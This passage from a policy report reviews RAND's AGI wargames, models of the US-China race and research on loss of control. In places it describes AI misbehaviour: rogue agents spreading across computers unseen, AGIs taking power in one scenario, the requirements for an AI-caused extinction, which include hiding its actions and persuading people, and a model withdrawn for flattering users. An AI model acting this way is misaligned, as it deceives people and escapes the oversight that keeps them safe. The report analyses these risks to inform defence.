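Analysts held 33 of the 39 places outside the fourth run, so it matters whether a finding came up in every run or only in some.

The best-supported findings are the need for attribution, the desire for targeted shutdowns and the back channel to China, which came up in all four runs, including the one made up entirely of officials. The concern about public reactions came up in two unidentified runs, which included only three officials if they were the first and third, but 14 if they were the second and fourth. The request for secure communications came from a single run, which may have had as few as one official or as many as 11.

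The participants' backgrounds hardly matter for the argument about secure communications, which is sound whoever made it. They matter more for claims about how officials would behave, such as the finding that uncertainty about further attacks would make players more aggressive. That view also came up in every run, but most of the people who expressed it have probably never had to recommend an attack to a president.

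The analysts may also have been unusually quick to suspect an AI. RAND chose them for their familiarity with AI and its security implications, and everyone had come to an exercise about AGI. In a real crisis, a committee of diplomats and generals might spend the first days considering only human enemies. If so, the risk of blaming the wrong country is greater than it appeared in the exercise.

### An accidental pandemic and a race for weapons

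In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, causing a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and nonstate groups race to acquire similar AI-enabled weapons. Shenk and colleagues ran the exercise ten times with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

The story combines two of Mitre and Predd's five problems: AI spreads dangerous knowledge, and the resulting fear makes governments compete for weapons. It also complicates the usual remedies, because a threat of retaliation might deter a government from using a virus but can't prevent an accident.

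Players' recommendations depended on four disputed judgments. One was whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats or a game changer. If it mainly helps people who already have training and laboratories, governments could expand their monitoring of known programs. If it lets new groups build weapons, or creates threats that existing defenses can't handle, monitoring known programs will miss much of the danger. Mitre distinguishes knowing how to build a weapon from actually building one, and AI would change the threat less if the practical work remained difficult.

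Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular threat actors. A restriction affects everyone who uses a model, including scientists working on vaccines, and it fails if people can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Focusing on threat actors leaves other scientists alone but requires intelligence agencies to identify those actors. This approach also has trouble preventing accidents like the one in the scenario, because a careless researcher may have no hostile intentions to discover.

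A third dispute concerned the thresholds for escalation and deterrence, such as what another country would have to do before the United States threatened or used force. A low threshold might lead Washington to punish a government for an accident or legitimate research, while a high one might delay action until the weapon was ready. As in Robot Insurgency, a threat of punishment is credible only if Washington can find out whom to punish.

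The last dispute was over how to balance security against scientific and commercial progress. Strict controls could keep dangerous tools away from some people, but they could also slow the development of treatments. The harm from that delay would be obvious during a pandemic, but before one, companies would notice the burden of the controls long before anyone noticed a disaster the controls had prevented.

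Despite these disagreements, the players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need. This is sensible because health authorities have to detect outbreaks whether they come from nature, an accident or an attack, and whether AI is a force multiplier or a game changer. Unlike a plan to isolate data centers, surveillance would benefit people even if no AI-generated virus ever appeared, so it meets RAND's stricter standard for a no-regret investment.

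Surveillance only gives governments more time to respond, though, and how well they can respond depends on other measures. According to a summary by the website ThinkTankWeekly, players in the exercise that Shenk and colleagues describe thought containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. They preferred resilience, including more medical countermeasures, partnerships between government and business, and better ways to detect threats. Players also asked for more intelligence and counterintelligence work and for better monitoring of who was acquiring dangerous capabilities, both of which would help more with the arms race than with the pandemic.

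The scenario may partly explain why players preferred resilience to containment. When the exercise begins, an AI system has already generated the virus and the virus has escaped, so containment has failed before players can recommend it. RAND could test this explanation by running a version that starts six months earlier, when only one company had a model capable of such work. If players still preferred surveillance to restrictions on the model, the finding would be much stronger.

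### Job losses without an enemy

The exercises on economic and social disruption have no attacker to identify or deter. Sytsma and three co-authors combine the results of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", whose players came from government, companies and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers so quickly that existing safety nets might fail.

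Speed matters because of how those safety nets work. Unemployment insurance lasts about six months in most US states, which helps someone who can find another job in the same occupation. It does much less for an accountant if companies have stopped employing accountants. Retraining is also harder to plan when nobody knows which occupation will lose jobs next. Many American workers also get health insurance through their employers, so mass layoffs would create several needs at once while reducing the payroll taxes that help pay for them.

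Sytsma and co-authors conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government currently has. This seems too strong for short-term relief, because the US government can move money quickly when Congress agrees to spend it. In spring 2020, it began sending pandemic payments to households about two weeks after they became law. Supporting millions of people for decades would be much harder, because Congress would need a lasting source of revenue and voters would have to accept the arrangement. The games examine a period in which social legitimacy and technical control might collapse along with the economy, and then even a well-funded program might not be enough.

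The players' warnings suggest that people from different sectors, given the same crisis, saw the same weakness in the safety net. An economist could estimate how many workers the present system could support, and for how long, at different rates of job loss.

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) considered how business and civil society could take on some of the government's work under existing laws and market conditions. They drew on published research, interviews and five RAND tabletop exercises. They argue that governments alone probably won't manage the risks in time, because private firms do most frontier research and technology is advancing faster than regulation.

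The most concrete advice is for companies that build or use AI. Frontier developers, cloud providers and companies using AI for high-risk work could set up separate risk teams, create formal ways to report problems to senior managers, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A smaller company could start by making one executive responsible for AI, listing where it uses AI, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure people can override AI in important decisions.

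These modest measures would also help with Robot Insurgency. Its players wanted to shut down dangerous machines but didn't know where the machines were or how to stop them. If companies had already listed their AI systems and tested ways to override them, officials could at least ask for that information. The lists would be less useful against agents that had spread to computers without the computers' owners knowing.

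Cibralic and colleagues also suggest that large customers, investors and insurers could demand safety measures as a condition of doing business. This could work faster than a law if a few buyers account for much of a developer's revenue, but the buyers have to care about harm to people outside the contract. An insurer has reason to care about an accident for which its client could be liable, but much less reason to worry about unemployment caused by a product that works as advertised.

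To support social stability, they propose that employers, unions, philanthropies and community groups plan for workforce transitions, pay for retraining, strengthen local resilience and provide credible information about AI. Private action looks like a weaker substitute for government here. A charity can help one town after a large employer automates its offices, but it can't replace wages across the country. Employers that automate to save money also have an incentive to spend as little as possible on workers they no longer need.

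Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that AI companies were working on "day after" scenarios for a public revolt. Such a revolt would threaten the companies' business as well as public order, so their plans might protect different things than a union's or a labor department's would. That is a good reason to include all three in the same exercise.

### Three exercises with European officials

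The European exercises involve a different conflict of interest, in which a government has to act against an AI developer it has supported. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session in Germany, the Netherlands and France had 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members, so the exercises provide more direct evidence about officials' concerns than the first three runs of Robot Insurgency do.

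The crisis begins with FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that the players' own government publicly backs and funds. Criminals are using it for large-scale cyberattacks. The government can pressure the developer, but doing so means admitting a failure and harming a company it considers a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model, which has few safety constraints and whose weights anyone can download, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

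This design shows how much a policy depends on having one cooperative company to regulate. If the players respond to the first turn by making FlowGPT's developer block suspicious users, criminals can switch to the new model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what they are doing. Measures that protect potential victims, such as fixing software flaws, would still help.

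Shamir and colleagues found that players spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. In Robot Insurgency, the deaths in Los Angeles make a crisis hard to dispute, but cybercrime is routine, and an AI could make it gradually worse without any single attack that would justify emergency powers. Players wanted thresholds agreed in advance. A government might, for example, call a cabinet meeting if attacks disrupted hospitals in several regions on the same day. A fixed threshold saves time, but criminals who learned of it could try to stay just below it.

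The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they had to rely on voluntary risk assessments from the developer, which had an interest in making the model look safe. Players wanted independent technical expertise and a regular flow of information from developers to government. They noted that a government could use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain that information. It should do so before it pays, since a developer that already has the money has less reason to cooperate.

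Players found specific, practical advice for the most exposed organizations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. A hospital can act on a message about which software to update, while a general warning about AI may only alarm its patients. The advice from Robot Insurgency was less specific, as players agreed on the need for effective messages but not on what people should do.

Players also wanted governments to review how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. Without that information, they couldn't decide which systems to protect first. They considered international cooperation necessary but too slow to negotiate during the crisis, so they favored agreements that countries could activate quickly. A remaining issue was whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Wider sharing would help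 more victims defend themselves, but it could also reveal to a hostile government which attacks its targets had detected.

### What recurs across the exercises

In October 2025, Girven promised a synthesis of all the scenarios. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026, although Sytsma and co-authors have combined the results of two scenarios. The comparison below is therefore this report's own, not RAND's. Only the Viral Uplift report gives a top-ranked need, so the other entries in the last column are judgments about what players needed before they could decide anything else.

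| Exercise | Trigger | Who is responsible | What players wanted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China funds a crash program, then a US company says it has reached AGI | The Chinese government and a US company | Experts who can judge both technical claims |
| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack kills 26 people | Unknown at first, then uncontrolled AI agents | Rapid attribution |
| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes | An accident, followed by states and groups seeking similar weapons | Biological surveillance and early warning |
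| Economic Crisis, and Business and Civil Society | AI disrupts the economy and society | No single attacker | Safety nets that can cope with sudden job losses |
| European exercises | Criminals misuse a government-backed model | Criminals, with a developer and government that failed to prevent it | A threshold for declaring a crisis |

The most consistent request, made in Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and all three European sessions, is for governments to be able to judge AI systems without relying on the companies that make them. Checking a company's claim to have built AGI requires access to its model and perhaps a few weeks of tests, while tracing a hostile agent means working from fragments of code from damaged networks and finding an answer within days. A government that hired experts in testing might therefore still lack the investigators it needed after an attack.

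Players also repeatedly wanted a working relationship with AI companies before a crisis. This is difficult because the companies have their own interests. In Two Moonshots, the company wants government support, and in the European exercises, it wants to protect its product. Regular contact could get information to officials faster, but it could also make them too trusting, which is another reason for the government to have its own experts.

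There was less agreement about cooperating with rivals. Players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted to work with China against the rogue agents. In Two Moonshots, only the players more worried about AI safety favored giving up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The European officials had to weigh sharing intelligence more widely against the risk of helping adversaries. Cooperation seems easiest to support when the other government clearly isn't the threat, as in the second turn of Robot Insurgency, but that may be the hardest thing to establish in a real attack.

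Resilience is another recurring theme, including backup systems, medical countermeasures and stronger cyberdefenses. It is most prominent in the exercises where the dangerous technology has already spread. In Two Moonshots, where nobody has confirmed that AGI exists, players talked more about speeding up American work or slowing China's. The timing of a scenario therefore probably influences whether players favor prevention or resilience.

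The economic games fit the pattern least well. A laboratory for analyzing AI could tell officials what a new system can do, but not how to support the people it replaces. The departments of labor and the treasury would need their own plans. So would legislators, who control spending but do not sit on the committee that most of the security exercises simulate.

Four runs of Robot Insurgency are too few to establish whether officials and analysts want different things. RAND's many unpublished runs could show this, but RAND would need to publish who played in each run and what they recommended.

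## Whether being first to AGI matters, and what a game model of the race shows

Players in Two Moonshots who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead wanted a more aggressive response to China. For reaching AGI first to bring that kind of dominance, four claims have to be true:

1. One country gets there clearly ahead of its rivals.
2. It turns AGI into military or economic power before the lead runs out.
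3. Its rivals can't copy or steal what it has.
4. Its rivals don't attack the project before it succeeds.

An argument can be weak even when each of its claims looks likely, because all of them have to hold. For illustration, if each of the four claims had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, there would be a 24 percent chance that all four held. A one-in-four chance of permanent domination would still alarm any government, but it would justify smaller risks than a near certainty would.

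### How each claim could fail

In the September 2025 Perry World House volume, which RAND co-commissioned, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They also expect a leader to be unsure how large its lead is and how long it will last, and therefore less willing to gamble on it. A lead of a few months could still matter a lot if the leader used its AI to speed up its own research.

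James Fearon, another contributor, points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm doesn't quickly give a country military power. Someone has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to learn to use the drones, which takes thousands of decisions by people who often disagree. Cyber operations are the most likely exception because software doesn't need a factory. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a large short-term advantage if it alone could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling an enemy's command systems.

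*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies to find out when an early lead fades and when it grows. The model tracks how far the follower trails in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Meanwhile, ideas spread to the follower and slow the leader down.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in some, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. The follower gained much more by responding while the gap was small than by waiting, and a late response usually failed if self-improving AI was driving the gap.

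RAND's newsletter article on the study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that past technological leads all eroded, but that matching a rival's AI models is different from matching its economic results. Sytsma's simulations show that lasting dominance is possible, but not how likely it is, because the results depend on the chosen ranges of assumptions. The simulations also assume that AGI can fully replace human labor and stays under control.

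The newsletter Import AI quotes a RAND paper's finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND author, argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI program aren't credible. China might not want to attack, since it could let American companies pay for the hard research and then try to use the results better than they do.

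### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House volume that faster development could make the world more stable. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when everyone expects it but nobody knows how close anyone else is. Governments that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms the rival. Kreps blames this kind of uncertainty for repeated US-Soviet crises between 1945 and 1962, and AI progress is harder to see than missiles.

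Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help afterward by simulating crises. Before ordering a blockade, for instance, a government could use a simulation to estimate how the blockade would affect the other country's politics and whether it might lead to war. Rivals could keep their own systems but agree on common ways to test them and present the results, which might make them less likely to misread each other.

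This argument depends on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of their training runs, and concedes that a country could lose out by being open while its rival hid its progress. A fast, secret race would end sooner, but each month would be more frightening because more could change unseen. Governments might also distrust a reassuring forecast from a rival's AGI.

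Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners. By 2025, outside testing of a new model often lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Testers had become more practiced, which explains part of the change. But companies were still releasing models with problems they could have found, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did.

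Brundage expects the consequences to get worse as armed forces adopt AI. Automated weapons could escalate a fight before any human understood what was happening, much as trading programs helped cause the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010. Other possible crises include a war to stop a rival's AI, a terrorist attack that AI made easier, and a loss of control over AI. The evidence of haste comes from commercial products, and armed forces may be more careful with weapons than companies are with chatbots, but Brundage expects competition to weaken that caution too.

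### What AGI could do to nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues that AGI won't undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a weak country can devastate a strong one without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and they would still do so if its opponent had an enormous AGI-driven economy.

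A country with AGI could escape this vulnerability only by destroying all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stopping almost all of them from arriving. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads in a single operation that nobody could rehearse. Even an AGI couldn't reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also use decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

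Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The stronger country can lose if its rival cares more about the outcome. Fearon therefore considers two of Mitre and Predd's problems, decisive weapons and shifts in the balance of power, too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. Fearon worries more about dangerous weapons in the hands of nonexperts. Fearon takes no considered position on AI systems that act on their own, so this case against racing doesn't depend on fear of losing control of them.

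The argument is strongest for the core territory of countries with nuclear weapons. Most countries have no such weapons, and Fearon accepts that AGI could help an attacker take territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. That leaves Taiwan exposed, and a US-China war could start there. Some ways of preserving deterrence would also be dangerous. A country might hide small nuclear devices in a rival's cities, but if the rival found one, that could start a war.

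Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders might attack because they feared a perfect first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. But they would also have to decide that attacking was better than waiting. Mueller describes three ways to influence that decision: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and making peace more attractive to the rival.

These strategies can work against each other. Leaving data centers exposed might reassure China that the United States can't misuse its lead, but would also make them easier to attack. A threat to hit China's AI facilities in return might not deter an attack, because a country that is losing the race could gain from an exchange that damaged both programs. Being able to identify an attacker is useful in almost any strategy. Mueller also advises the US government not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, though AI companies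 have good reason to do so when they want investment.

### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe think traditional arms control will fail because civilian and military AI are too similar and too widespread. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examined an AI model closely enough to rule out military use might learn trade secrets and military weaknesses.

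They suggest that the leading countries and companies instead form a cartel to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI. Members could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special hardware, or require them to explain their decisions in ways civilian systems don't. Rocketry provides a precedent. Early missiles and space rockets looked alike, but governments later put their missiles in hardened underground silos and kept space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

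Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments could buy only from members, as some retailers sell only certified wood. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

But a watermark identifies only the systems that a government admits are military. A country that wanted to cheat would leave it off, so inspectors would still have to examine supposedly civilian models. Vaynman and Volpe also say the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small advantage that didn't stay secret for long, and if the first country to reach AGI didn't gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. The race would already be much less dangerous under those conditions. If being first were decisive, the cartel would probably fall apart when governments needed it most.

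### Where the contributors disagree

The Perry World House volume contrasts Kreps's case for speed with Brundage's warning against it. They disagree partly because their timelines differ. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A pace Kreps would call fast could therefore still be much slower than the one Brundage fears.

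Kreps and Brundage both want governments to track computing power. Kreps hopes that fear of miscalculation will persuade rivals to reveal some of their progress voluntarily, but Brundage expects countries to need verified rules, with penalties such as losing access to advanced chips.

Brundage and Fearon also disagree about how likely an attack is. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks, leaving no time to develop the kind of habits and agreements that eventually stabilized the Cold War. Fearon doubts that many leaders would find a nuclear first strike worth the risk, even if their chances improved. Mueller is closer to Fearon on this. Deterrence has usually worked, and Mueller sees no clear reason for AI to change that unless leaders come to believe AI makes the world far more dangerous.

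The sharpest disagreement is over inspection. Brundage would model part of a verification system on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The proposal relies on the fact that few companies make advanced chips. Vaynman and Volpe call proposals for a similar AI agency fundamentally flawed and think the technology lacks chokepoints.

Each side may be right about a different kind of rule. Inspectors might be able to check how many chips a company used for a training run without seeing its data or code. They would have much more trouble proving that a finished model had no military use, and Brundage agrees that they probably couldn't tell from outward signs. This favors limiting the size of training runs over banning military AI, as long as size remains a good guide to danger.

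### Root's series of games

Root models the race as a series of games between the United States and China, adding one complication at a time:

1. **A single round.** The economy grows most if both countries cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage.
2. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might now produce a destabilizing weapon, so falling behind could cost a country more than growth.
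3. **Repeated play.** The two countries meet again and can respond to what happened before.
4. **Preemptive strikes.** A country can attack before its rival succeeds, so each has to worry about waiting too long.
5. **Accumulating risk.** Misuse, misalignment and proliferation add to a danger that both countries share. This could give them reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

The single round is a prisoner's dilemma, and Root finds that wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes each make the competition worse.

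The result for repeated play is surprising, because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. But the threat of punishment is weak if cheating might produce a weapon that ends the contest, since the loser may never get a chance to retaliate.

Accumulating risk could lead countries to cooperate, but perhaps too late. Early in the race, the shared danger is small and countries are strongly tempted to compete. By the time the danger is large enough to change their choices, they may already have built the systems that create it.

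### When racing pays

An earlier RAND model gives an exact condition for when shared danger changes the incentives. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model uses four quantities:

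- *A* is the value of AGI to the country that develops it first.
- *B* is its value to the other country, which adopts it later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still wins against one that accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- *c* is the expected harm to each country if either accelerates.

If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of winning and expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when:

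(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and 60 to the follower, and a careful country has a 25 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. The expected gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 40, or 10. If the expected harm is below 10, each country will accelerate whatever the other does. If the harm is above 10, neither wants to be the first to accelerate.

However, if one country accelerates, the other's best response is to accelerate too. Both face the harm either way, and accelerating at least restores the second country's even chance of winning.

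In this formula, first-mover advantage is *A* − *B*, the difference between the payoffs for coming first and second. AGI could be very valuable without causing a race if the follower got most of the benefit. Sharing medicines or access to AGI could therefore make restraint easier, but a compounding lead of the kind Sytsma describes would make it harder.

Abraham and colleagues also consider what countries earn while they wait for AGI. Let *p* be the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, *C* what each country earns per round if both keep to the baseline, and *F* what a country earns if it accelerates alone. If countries choose one pace and stick to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when:

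((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

Restraint is easier when AGI is far away, if careful development earns more in the meantime. But companies already sell AI, and faster development may earn them more, in which case believing that AGI is far away could make the race harder to stop. If *p* is 0.9 and accelerating earns one extra unit per round, the expected harm has to exceed the first-mover gain by nine units before restraint is stable.

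If two countries can respond to each other, each can also promise to keep to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate forever. If AGI is likely to take many rounds, this threat can sustain restraint as long as a round of mutual restraint is better for both countries than a round of mutual acceleration. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other cheats, which is why Abraham and colleagues consider verification so important.

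### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from either model. In each cell, the first payoff goes to the United States and the second to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, even though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

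Now suppose that racing endangers both countries. Each country's expected loss is 1.2 if only one races and 1.8 if both do. An expected loss of 1.2 could mean a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 120.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 3, 3 | −1.2, 2.8 |
| **The US races** | 2.8, −1.2 | −0.8, −0.8 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.8. If China races, the United States still does better by racing, because losing 0.8 is better than losing 1.2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the problem is now whether each side trusts the other to hold back.

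The payoffs determine how much trust they need. By holding back, the United States gains 0.2 if China does the same but loses 0.4 if China races, so it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will too. Better inspections could help by raising that confidence, even if they didn't change the payoffs.

The result also depends on how much danger each racer adds. The first country to race has to create an expected loss of more than 1, or a country would still gain by racing alone. If the second racer also added more than 1, holding back would be best whatever the other country did, and trust would no longer matter. In this example the second racer adds only 0.6, so once one country is racing, the other can't prevent most of the danger by staying out.

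### Two governments, many companies

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on how dangerous acceleration is. If they disagree, convincing one government of the risk isn't enough to prevent a race while the other remains optimistic. Suppose China thought that racing alone would create an expected loss of 0.8. It would then expect a payoff of 3.2 from racing and 3 from holding back, so it would race. The United States would then race too, even if it still expected losses of 1.2 from one racer and 1.8 from two.

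Nobody has measured these payoffs. The worked example produces a problem of trust because of the numbers chosen for it, and slightly different ones would produce a different game. The models can show which beliefs would make cooperation possible, but not whether those beliefs are true. People also disagree about whether to call the race a prisoner's dilemma, and one forum post is titled *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*.

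The games in Root and in Abraham and colleagues each have two players, and Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what companies do. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) instead describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. An American company might race because it fears another American company, even if the US and Chinese governments both want to slow down. Brundage's evidence of corner-cutting is also about companies. A government that wanted to hold back would first have to make its companies hold back, which requires laws, inspectors and political support that the games assume are already in place.

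More players also make trust harder. Suppose five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, and one racer is enough to restart the race. The chance that all five hold back is only 59 percent, below the two-thirds that the example requires. US regulation could raise that figure before any treaty with China, by making it harder for an American company to race on its own.

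## How loss of control is weighed against competition with China

In the last of Root's games, a shared danger could give the United States and China a reason to cooperate. Losing control of AI is probably the gravest such danger. RAND's researchers take it seriously but rarely say how heavily to weigh it against the danger of falling behind China.

### Where each danger appears

Mitre and Predd treat loss of control as part of one of their five problems. Mitre told the senators that it was the extreme form of the fourth, in which an AGI acts independently. Three of the others (decisive weapons, gradual shifts in power and instability) are mostly about states trying to get ahead of one another.

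The eight futures are harder to count because most of them involve both dangers. The table below uses only Pavel and colleagues' story about each future, not their discussion of its assumptions. AI misbehavior counts if a malfunction, or an AI with its own goals, changes the course of the story. US-China rivalry counts if the story depends on how the two countries compete or which of them gains.

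| Future | AI misbehavior | US-China rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | No | Yes: the allies deny China chips and data |
| Cold War 2 | No | Yes: both build AGI and compete everywhere |
| The Wild Frontier | Yes: dangerous systems malfunction | No |
| The Corked Bottle | Yes: an accident leads to a treaty | Yes: both countries evade the treaty |
| The New '90s | No | Yes: the United States leaves its rivals behind |
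| Authoritarian Advantage | No | Yes: China gains influence as America retreats |
| The AGI Coup | Yes: AGIs take power | No: the racing is mostly between companies |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | No | Yes: China fears permanent decline |

AI misbehavior matters in three futures, and AI takes power in only one of those. Rivalry matters in six.

Yet Pavel and colleagues conclude that the challenge of alignment "underlies all scenarios". This is consistent with the count, because a scenario can depend on alignment without mentioning it. In the New '90s, nobody loses control of AGI because the scenario assumes that developers have solved alignment. Even in Mushroom Cloud Computing, where AGI doesn't exist yet, China's fear of a permanent American advantage makes sense only if its leaders think the United States could control an AGI it built.

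Still, if alignment matters that much, the scenarios should have varied it more. Pavel and colleagues varied who develops AGI and who gains from it, but they did not write a version of either future favorable to the United States in which American AGI turns out to be unreliable. Their interviewees worried about this, and some compared the risk of losing control to the nuclear threat.

### Futures that assume AI stays under control

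In the coalition future, Pavel and colleagues assume that policymakers and developers can make AGI reliable. They call this a significant assumption and note that researchers still debate whether and how it can be done. AI is also reliable in Authoritarian Advantage, where China replaces workers with "loyal AIs".

Assuming that alignment works affects the advice drawn from a scenario. Pavel and colleagues recommend keeping the US lead in AI partly because it helps in several favorable futures. Alignment works in those futures, so they provide no evidence that a lead would help if alignment failed. Scenario writers do have to hold some things fixed, though, and a reader who wants to think about alliances or export controls may not want every scenario to end in a malfunction.

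### How rivalry makes control harder

Elsewhere, Pavel and colleagues treat competition as a cause of unsafe AI. In their Cold War 2 scenario, different safety standards in the United States and China make a catastrophic failure more likely. Pavel and colleagues compare this to biotechnology, where weak international coordination has hindered universal safety standards. In their AGI Coup scenario, companies and states that deploy AI cautiously fall behind those that don't.

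Industries have often added safeguards only after serious accidents, as happened with nuclear reactors, commercial aviation and cars, which gained seat belts. This approach works only if people can still change the design after the accident, and a real loss of control might prevent that.

Some invented numbers show what a government would need to know before deciding to race. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of reaching AGI first from 50 to 70 percent, but that the haste lowers the chance that the winner can control its AGI from 90 to 80 percent. Count a controlled American AGI as worth 100, a controlled Chinese one as 0, and an uncontrolled one as a loss of *L*. The United States then expects:

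- without racing: 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.1*L* = 45 − 0.1*L*
- with racing: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.2*L* = 56 − 0.2*L*

Racing is better only if *L* is below 110, which means an uncontrolled AGI could be worse than a Chinese victory by only about as much as a Chinese victory is worse than an American one. Most people who take loss of control seriously think it would be far worse than that.

However, if racing lowers the chance of control by one percentage point instead of ten, racing is better as long as *L* is below 1,730. Two officials could agree on how terrible an uncontrolled AGI would be and still disagree about racing if one thinks competition seriously weakens safety work and the other thinks it barely does. Nobody has measured this effect for AGI.

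### Whether AI could cause human extinction

Other RAND researchers have studied AI as a danger in its own right, apart from any contest with China. The most extreme case is the subject of *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency report, explained the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

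Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilization as extinction, since survivors might rebuild. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change.

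RAND researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens worried the team more. A combination of them could probably kill close to 100 percent of people, and an AI might spread them around the world quickly. Its main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

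Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction either, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange production of the gases without international monitors noticing.

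So the team found extinction very hard to bring about but couldn't rule it out. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need, all of them together:

1. an objective that involves causing extinction
2. control over the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
4. the ability to keep going after the people who support it are gone

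Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. The list is useful because a government that reliably blocked any one of the four would prevent this kind of extinction without solving alignment in general.

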